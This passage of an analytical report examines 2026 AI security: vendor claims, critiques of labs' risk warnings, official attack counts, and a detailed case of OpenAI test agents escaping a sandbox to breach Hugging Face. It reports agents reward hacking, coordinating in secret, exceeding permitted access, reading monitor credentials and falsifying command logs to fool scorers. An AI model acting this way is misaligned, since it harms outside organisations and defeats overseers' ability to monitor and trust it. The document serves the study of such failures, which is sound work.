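Schneier's complaint that Anthropic withheld the details is partly justified, because outsiders can't judge how dangerous the typical flaw is. The patches partly address this, since maintainers outside Anthropic looked at those 629 reports and thought the flaws worth fixing. That is better confirmation than a vendor's survey gets.

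Unlike those patches, Palo Alto Networks' four-hour rule protects only paying customers and leaves the flaw in place for everyone else. Glasswing is thus the clearest case in 2026 of fear of a model leading to wide public protection, and customers didn't buy most of that protection. Glasswing doesn't address biological weapons, and it helps with loss of control only by fixing flaws that an escaped agent might use.

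The value of the head start depends on how long it lasted. Arora told analysts in September that open-weight models could already compete with Mythos at this work. He has an interest in saying so, because urgency helps sell firewalls. But if he is even roughly right, attackers could start finding the same flaws while most were still unpatched. More money for the people who check reports and write patches would probably have done more for public safety than a better model for finding flaws. Arora said that customers, too, were tired of hearing about new vulnerabilities and wanted to know what to do about them.

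Restricting the model also gave some sellers something their rivals couldn't offer. Palo Alto Networks advertises that it was the first certified commercial partner for Mythos 5 and uses the model in a service that stress-tests customers' systems. The companies best placed to judge the danger of Mythos therefore also sell protection against models like it, though that doesn't make the restriction insincere.

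### The charge that warnings are marketing

In early September 2026, shortly before Anthropic's expected IPO, people inside the company said that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity. Axios asked analysts and investors whether this bothered them, for *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said no. Mandeep Singh, who leads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, thought the danger was good for AI companies, because businesses and governments would have to spend money on AI to defend themselves. He said this kind of attention is "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow".

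Singh described a mechanism but gave no sales figures. The spending he had in mind would go to AI companies in general, not necessarily to anything that makes a catastrophe less likely. Others were less sure that alarm is good for business. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, said some of his peers feared the alarm would lead the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute theirs. Mark Malek of the investment firm Siebert worried much more about an operational failure like CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update than about existential risk, because existential risk is hard to hedge.

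Critics go further and call the warnings a strategy. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, compares AI companies with tobacco companies. Tobacco executives answered evidence of harm by calling for more research, and Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives talk about enormous future harms, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only its makers can control the technology. He points out that executives including Elon Musk called for a moratorium on new models in March 2023 and then didn't observe it. He says American and European policy documents on AI risk did not mention the collapse of society before 2023. By September of that year the president of the European Commission was repeating the warning, and months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI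 Act.

The dates fit Kayser-Bril's account, but they also fit other explanations. ChatGPT had appeared a few months before the moratorium letter, and academics with nothing to sell were also raising the alarm. Kayser-Bril himself thinks it more likely that executives noticed the story worked than that they planned it together. If the aim was to avoid regulation, the results have been mixed. California now has a law on catastrophic risk that applies to the companies that gave the warnings, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two best models for several weeks.

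Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls the labs' warnings about their own products "doom trolling." He argues that if the labs believe their products may ruin the economy or kill everyone, they should stop at once and try to stop their rivals, and that otherwise they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. He compares them to Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames and that it can do nothing as long as less cautious manufacturers exist.

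The labs would say that Newport has left out a third position, which is that the danger is real but a careful company that quit would leave the field to careless ones. Newport finds that excuse absurd in Ford's case. It would be less absurd if one manufacturer's fire could burn down every city, and if a safer manufacturer could show the others how to prevent it. It is hard to establish whether Anthropic has made its rivals safer, and the excuse is suspiciously convenient. But a person can believe it honestly, so the dilemma doesn't prove cynicism. One of Newport's readers mentioned the fossil fuel companies, which knew about a grave danger and hid it. Treating every company that admits a danger as a fraud unless it closes would encourage more companies to do the same.

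Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher who thinks fears of extinction are unrealistic, lists several incentives to warn of AI doom in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. Warnings can burden competitors with regulation, attract investors by making the technology seem powerful, and be an easy way to get attention. He also says that people who persuade lawmakers to impose safety rules can build businesses that help companies comply, an incentive that applies directly to AI security products. He cites such a conflict of interest involving a backer of SB-1047, an earlier California bill. Ng adds that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, so he prefers to argue about policies on their merits.

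Several facts count against the view that the fear is mainly a sales technique. People were writing about dangerous AI before any of today's leading labs existed. Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek sell or release models without such warnings, though this shows only that a company can do without them. Anthropic's public statements haven't consistently been alarming when it was seeking money. Amodei published a very optimistic essay in 2024 while the company was raising money, but its alarming statements of September 2026 came just before its share sale. The best evidence comes from people who spoke out at their own expense. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, was prepared to give up shares worth millions of dollars so that he could criticise OpenAI, his former employer, which shows that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong.

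Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. A disinterested expert would warn you 90% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not, so a warning from that expert raises the chance to 50%. A seller would warn you 95% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the time if it were not, so the seller's warning raises the chance only to about 12%. The seller's motive makes the warning nearly worthless as evidence, but it doesn't push the chance below the original 10%. Concluding that the danger is unreal because the seller profits from it is as large a mistake as simply believing the seller.

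The patches and government tests provide independent evidence about Mythos. There is much less independent evidence about a permanent loss of control, and the labs' warnings and critics' suspicions add little to it.

### Sellers' numbers

Security vendors also publish statistics about today's threats, which outsiders can sometimes check. AvePoint, which sells data governance software, said after the July intrusion into Hugging Face that 88% of organisations had suffered at least one security incident involving an AI agent in the past year. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) repeated the figure but warned that AvePoint has a commercial interest in it.

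The figure could be accurate and still mean little. Because it counts organisations with "at least one" incident, an agent that opened the wrong folder counts as much as one that leaked every customer's records. It also doesn't account for how many agents each organisation runs. If a company has 50 agents and each has about a 4% chance of an incident in a year, the chance of at least one is 88%. With 1,500 agents, a chance of about 0.14% each gives the same result. So the figure is compatible with agents that are dangerous or agents that very rarely go wrong. AvePoint also found that one organisation in five couldn't say whether its staff were using unauthorised AI tools, and such an organisation can hardly have an accurate count of incidents.

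ThreatDown, another vendor, produced a better statistic, because anyone can check it on a public website. It counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face that describe themselves as free of guardrails, and 22 million downloads of them in 30 days. Downloads do not measure how many people use these models or how many of those users are criminals. But the count shows that anyone who wants a model without safeguards can get one, which limits what guardrails on other models can do against misuse.

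CrowdStrike reported in February that attacks using AI had risen by 89% in a year. That figure depends on how the company decides that an attacker used AI, and on whether it has become better at detecting it. Such attributions can be poorly supported. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a 2025 working paper by researchers at MIT Sloan and the vendor Safe Security, attributed to AI about 80% of the ransomware attacks it examined, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. MIT's name made the figure look independent despite the vendor's involvement. MIT Sloan took the paper down after the security researcher Kevin Beaumont and others objected that it offered no good evidence that the gangs it named were using AI in this way.

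A demonstration can be more convincing than a survey, though the seller still chooses how to describe it. In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking its bug bounty rules. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

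Both companies had something to gain from their version of events, since Cathedral wanted customers and Anthropic was about to sell shares. But they agree that agents got into part of a leading AI lab through a supplier. This was a near-term harm, and it would have been a step towards a serious one if the agents had reached the model weights, because a thief with the weights could remove the safeguards. Neither account suggests that the agents came close.

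### What official counts show

The vendors were right that the threat was growing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which has its own interests but doesn't profit from security sales, reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining automated hacking tools, originally made for red-teaming, with cheap open models or with access bought from illicit resellers.

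The NCSC gives much less support to the idea that companies need a new class of product. It found that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting was new, and that AI tools gave them no ability a typical attacker lacked. The attacks had changed in speed, scale, persistence and cost, which left less room for error for organisations that neglect the basics. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports the agency's view that good ordinary practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. That practice includes prompt patching, a second login step and fewer systems open to the internet. For some of these measures, staff time is a bigger expense than licences.

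Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose at least sevenfold, from under 7 to about 52. The count is useful because nobody compiled it to sell anything. However, one breach at a shared supplier can produce reports from many of its customers, and although many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, the count doesn't establish how many. It is good evidence that something got much worse in the autumn, but only moderate evidence about the cause.

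Companies bought more security from the spring onwards, and reported attacks rose sharply in the autumn. Attacks might have been worse without the products, and the organisations that suffered breaches may not be the ones that bought them, so the rise does not show that the products failed. A vendor's record quarter is not evidence of safety either, because sellers can do well both when protection succeeds and when it is missing. Arora told analysts that he expected major breaches in the coming years among customers that were slow to modernise, and that this would be "a tailwind for all of us in this space".

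The NCSC wants organisations to spend more. In November its head said Britain should expect AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and the agency blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026). Woollacott (2026), in *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, reports that operators of critical infrastructure need to invest much more and use the help already available. For them, an ordinary purchase, such as a replacement for equipment that no longer receives patches, may reduce a serious risk.

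A week after its reassuring remarks about familiar weaknesses, the NCSC published a more worrying assessment. Two AI models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking exercise, a practice network with no deliberately planted flaws. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours. The two statements are consistent, since the November one described what criminals were doing and the December one described what the best models could do in a test. Ordinary practice was enough against the autumn's attacks, but organisations will have to act much faster once criminals have models like those. An organisation that takes 55 days to install a patch will need to change how it works or buy one of the products Arora sells.

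## The Hugging Face intrusion: security tools against AI agents acting on their own

Sales figures don't measure whether security tools work, but we can learn where the tools fail from a well-documented accident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face, without instructions to attack it. Both companies were running security tools, and some of them worked. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives enough dates and times to compare what the tools detected with what people decided to do.

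### Why the agents broke in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find a flaw in software and use it to break in. OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct route to the internet. The agents that did most of the damage ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and didn't intend to release.

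Some of the tasks may have been impossible. There are 198 that no model has ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as any other task. The agents rarely gave up when the intended method failed, and instead looked for another way to get a passing score.

Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as its designers intended. OpenAI found an example in the training of the models involved. An agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it got into the place where OpenAI kept the original, copied it and earned a reward, which reinforced the cheating. Most of the cheating OpenAI found was milder, such as looking up an answer on a public website. In a hacking test, though, a model can cheat by using the skills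 being tested.

OpenAI says the agents carried out the attack to look for solutions to their tasks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, think most of them wanted to learn how the scoring worked. They investigated for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They found that within hours the agents had worked out how to produce passing answers, but expected the scorer to check how they had got them. Hundreds of agents therefore attacked another company largely to get around a check that, as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never added.

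### The alerts and what people did about them

The first warning came in late May from a team at OpenAI, which noticed an agent using an improvised message board and cases of agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI's report mentions no action in response. Security tools began raising alerts a month later.

| Date in 2026 | What the tools detected | What people did | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
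| 27 June | Agents probing OpenAI's research network | Traced the activity to ExploitGym and let the test continue | Human response |
| 5 July | The breakdown of an internal service that agents had taken over | Repaired the service and restarted the tests on 7 July | The tool was late and the response too narrow |
| 11–13 July | Nothing at OpenAI, while its agents attacked Hugging Face | Nothing | Placement of the monitoring |
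| Week of 13 July | An intruder in Hugging Face's systems | Removed the intruder and announced the intrusion on 16 July | The tool worked, but too late to prevent the damage |
| 19 July | Agents attacking OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping the test after five and a half hours | Placement, and speed of response |

The 27 June alert was the best chance to prevent the break-in. The tool worked, and staff who investigated the alert discovered that agents in the test were exchanging messages and using an internal service to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test. The first breach of Hugging Face came two weeks later. ExploitGym is designed to make models hack things, so an alert about hacking may have looked like a sign that the test was running normally, and a more accurate tool wouldn't have corrected that mistake.

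By 5 July, agents had controlled the internal service for nine days, and the alert came only after their traffic overloaded it. This time staff took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, repaired the flaw and reported it to the software's maker. But the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise how significant the agents' communication was. In effect, OpenAI treated the episode as a flaw in one piece of software rather than as a sign that the agents would look for another. The agents reached the internet again within two days of the repair.

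Nothing at OpenAI raised an alarm during the attack on Hugging Face because the company hadn't deployed its existing monitoring software where it was needed. The software read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the software hadn't covered every run in which models used tools.

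According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort its security signals, and a combination of those signals revealed the intruder. Staff then used other AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. But the attackers had needed less than 13 hours to go from running code on one machine to administrator access across several groups of machines. Most of the attack happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day. The company found no tampering with the public models that other people download. Such tampering could have spread the harm much further.

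OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned attacks on its own systems, not the Hugging Face intrusion. The attackers were agents, some of them running on a different research model. Before staff began stopping the test, the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion only on the following day. Three days earlier, it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

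All three of OpenAI's alerts came on a Saturday or Sunday. That may be a coincidence, and OpenAI doesn't blame staffing. But agents don't slow down at weekends, so a company that buys a monitor also needs someone on duty with the authority to stop an experiment. A general cybersecurity monitor raised the alerts of 27 June and 19 July. Companies bought more security products in the following months, but another product would have helped OpenAI little in June if staff had responded to its alerts in the same way.

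### When guardrails block the defenders

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading models from commercial providers. That meant sending large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the credentials in the attack records inside the company. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) points out how odd it was that a Chinese model helped defend an American company that an American model had hacked.

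Narayanan and Kapoor describe this weakness in their phishing example. Here it hindered only the defender, because OpenAI had turned off the equivalent filters for the attacking agents. Hugging Face advises companies to prepare for an emergency by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. It doesn't conclude that providers should remove the guardrails from hosted models. The advice is good for a company with suitable hardware and staff, but harder for a small business or a hospital to follow.

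Providers could also approve investigators in advance and relax the filters for them, although attackers would then try to pass as investigators. Restricting open-weight models would have a drawback too, since it might have left Hugging Face without its fallback. But attackers can also download these models, so this drawback doesn't settle the argument over them.

The intrusion is also a clear example of an externality, because OpenAI decided how to protect its test and Hugging Face suffered part of the harm when the protection failed. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for the details of the hack and for $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defences. OpenAI has since published many of the details.

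### Would the safeguards OpenAI gives customers have stopped the attack?

OpenAI's later tests are encouraging. The models it sells run with standing instructions and surrounding software that steer them away from harmful actions. In preliminary experiments, this production set-up could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also ran records of the incident through its review system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they take effect. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. OpenAI says its current monitor of the models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

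These results make it plausible that the same safeguards prevent many accidents among customers. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI would have prevented this one, partly because the test involved tens of thousands of agents. If 700 out of 20,000 agents (3.5%) joined the attack, a hundredfold reduction would leave seven on average. If the agents acted independently, the chance that none would attack would be below 0.1%. But they influenced one another, so with fewer agents looking for ways to cheat, perhaps none would have got as far as Hugging Face. However, a single agent devised the first successful method of getting data out of Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds were using it within hours.

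A replay also assumes that the agents would have behaved the same way with the safeguard in place. These agents expected an automated scorer to read their records, and they responded by trying to falsify them. Some learned to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. More than 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained such false entries, though all were small, easily noticed trials. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that reach its monitors. But if the agents can falsify a command's output, even an intact log may mislead a monitor. This weakens Hobbhahn's hope that monitors can rely on a model's actions when its reasoning becomes unreadable.

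OpenAI also improved its ability to detect this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so replaying the same incident is a lenient test. A monitor that flagged everything would also pass, and the technical report doesn't give a false alarm rate. If 1% of 20,000 harmless runs set off an alarm, and each alarm took half an hour to check, staff would spend 100 hours checking them. A more convincing test would use attacks that the monitor's builders had never seen and count the false alarms.

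Even a perfect alert helps only if people act on it. OpenAI's staff already had an alert two weeks before the breach, so another one a day before would have made a difference only if they had responded differently. OpenAI has also replayed other cases in which one of its models misbehaved during internal use. Its new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. In one of the missed cases, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried and failed to get into some belonging to other employees. The 27 June alert was also about agents exploring a network. A reviewer who sees such behaviour doesn't yet know whether it is minor, because that depends on what the agent does next.

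OpenAI's production filters would have flagged the hacking as unsafe, but a test of a model's full hacking ability has to run without filters that block hacking, so the sandbox and the staff have to provide the protection instead.

### What the outside investigators could check

METR and Redwood had three researchers at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but the researchers found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026) describes agents that ended their runs to gather information for the others, giving up their chance of a pass. It estimates that GPT-5.6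 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

This cooperation is a problem for monitors that score one action at a time. One agent may post a file that another uses hours later, and neither step need look alarming by itself. Hugging Face's system detected the intrusion by combining signals. A monitor designed for a few coding agents at a bank might need substantial changes to recognise a plan spread across hundreds of agents, which limits how well it would transfer to a lab.

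The agents also made detection easier by writing openly about cheating. The investigators found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the automated scorer. A monitor that read their reasoning would have had plenty to find. This is a good reason to use such monitors now, but it won't hold if later models stop writing their plans down.

OpenAI limited the investigation to events up to 13 July. It excluded the earlier misbehaviour in training, the later attack on its own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards, and the quality of its own investigation and planned repairs. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts. Because these were so long, the researchers left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the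 investigated agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The researchers say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

They also admit that, while drafting and editing, they considered whether their report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators. They stand by their findings and deserve credit for disclosing this. But an investigator who needs an invitation has some reason to be gentle even without a fee, much as Anderson's commercial laboratories had reason to please the vendors who chose them. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, and checking its claims was outside their remit, so the hundredfold reduction and the claim about the earlier alert still depend on OpenAI's word.

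### Whether better security alone could prevent a repeat

The case for concentrating on security is that a sandbox can contain an agent whatever the agent is trying to do. If the sandbox in this incident had held, the agents would have gone on cheating without harming Hugging Face. OpenAI says that groups of agents don't change the basic rules of defence, such as giving each program access only to what it needs. It also calls the incident an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents in.

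OODA Loop's *What Happened* blames the training. It argues that models were already sharing ways to cheat while OpenAI was training them, when a hacking test could not explain the behaviour, and that OpenAI continued the training from there. OpenAI's own data supports much of this criticism. In the training runs OpenAI reviewed, cheating, unauthorised probing of its systems and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication all became more common as training went on. Stronger containment would not remove a model's learned tendency to look for weaknesses in it.

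Experience since July suggests that containment needs constant repair. In September, after OpenAI had strengthened its defences, another research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. This was a much better response than the one in June. The September incident makes it harder to believe that the earlier one was a rare accident, though it doesn't show that containment is hopeless.

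Several layers of security are better than one if they don't fail together. If each of three independent barriers stops 90% of attempts, only one attempt in 1,000 gets past them all. But a group of persistent agents can make thousands of attempts. The barriers also may not be independent. The secrets that the agents read on 19 July included credentials for the monitoring tool, so one successful break-in might have helped them disable it.

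OpenAI now accepts that security isn't enough by itself, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes strengthening alignment, monitoring, security and incident response together. OODA Loop still thinks the company hasn't understood the problem with its training. Better security, or a different decision on 27 June, could well have prevented this intrusion. But if security were the whole plan for more capable agents, defenders would have to keep finding the important gaps before the agents do. Alignment training would be needed to reduce how often agents look for those gaps.

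### Low risk because the models were limited

Anthropic has had similar accidents on a smaller scale. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to it. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. The fourth had happened in January, but nobody found it until August. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious.

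That August, Anthropic also published a long assessment of the risks from its models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's analysis of the assessment for security specialists, notes that the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that one of its filters for chemical and biological requests had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months, so a guardrail can fail for most of a year without causing a visible accident.

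In October, METR reviewed the part about misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the strength of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the assessment. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

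Anthropic's argument about misalignment in its *Risk Report* (2026) also begins with limited ability, claiming first that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Among the limitations, Anthropic lists that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes and could change suddenly as models grow. This kind of argument gets weaker as models become more capable, so safeguards have to provide more of the protection. If METR is right, Anthropic hadn't yet shown that its safeguards could do so.

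METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on much more non-public information. It also found that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, this time through the automation of AI research, but METR considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported in October that METR had also found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

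### What OpenAI had changed by November

OpenAI's first changes addressed failures in where it placed monitoring and how staff responded to alerts. By 18 August, it required monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning runs that involved both tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. In June, staff had let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

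The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, while Apollo's standard monitor adds 3–5% to costs. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that closely supervising a lab's best models costs considerably more than the product a bank would buy. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in August.

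In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a detailed argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but OpenAI described full ones for AI as an aspiration. The next major restriction was reported in October, when OpenAI said it was cutting off internet access for frontier model training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

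The rules OpenAI published on 18 November combine these measures. Frontier training runs without live internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A central system can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A model needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. The 35-second limit is far shorter than the five and a half hours of 19 July, but the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order, and much of the delay in July was presumably spent working out what the alert meant.

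OpenAI appears to have built most of these protections itself. CrowdStrike helped check the investigation's findings, so security companies had a part in the recovery. But the important changes were to OpenAI's own systems and its rules about when staff must stop. Those rules could reduce serious risk if OpenAI follows them even when pausing is expensive.

### What a single case can show

This case disproves the assumptions that a lab will stop a test when its alarm works and that agents attack outsiders only when somebody tells them to. But we can't tell from one case how often such things happen. Anthropic found four incidents in about 481 million transcripts, many of them from work unrelated to hacking. At OpenAI, about 700 agents out of tens of thousands joined one attack in a few days. Averaging the two rates would be misleading, because the danger depends heavily on the task, the model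 and the route to the internet.

Nobody knows how many similar cases have gone unnoticed. OpenAI linked its agents to this intrusion partly because Hugging Face had detected and announced it. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, even though nobody is known to have tried to conceal it.

The harm was also near-term. The agents took credentials, some private data and four private code repositories, and they seem to have been pursuing test scores, not lasting control. They set off one alarm by probing a network and another by overloading a service. A model trying to stay hidden would have good reason to avoid both.
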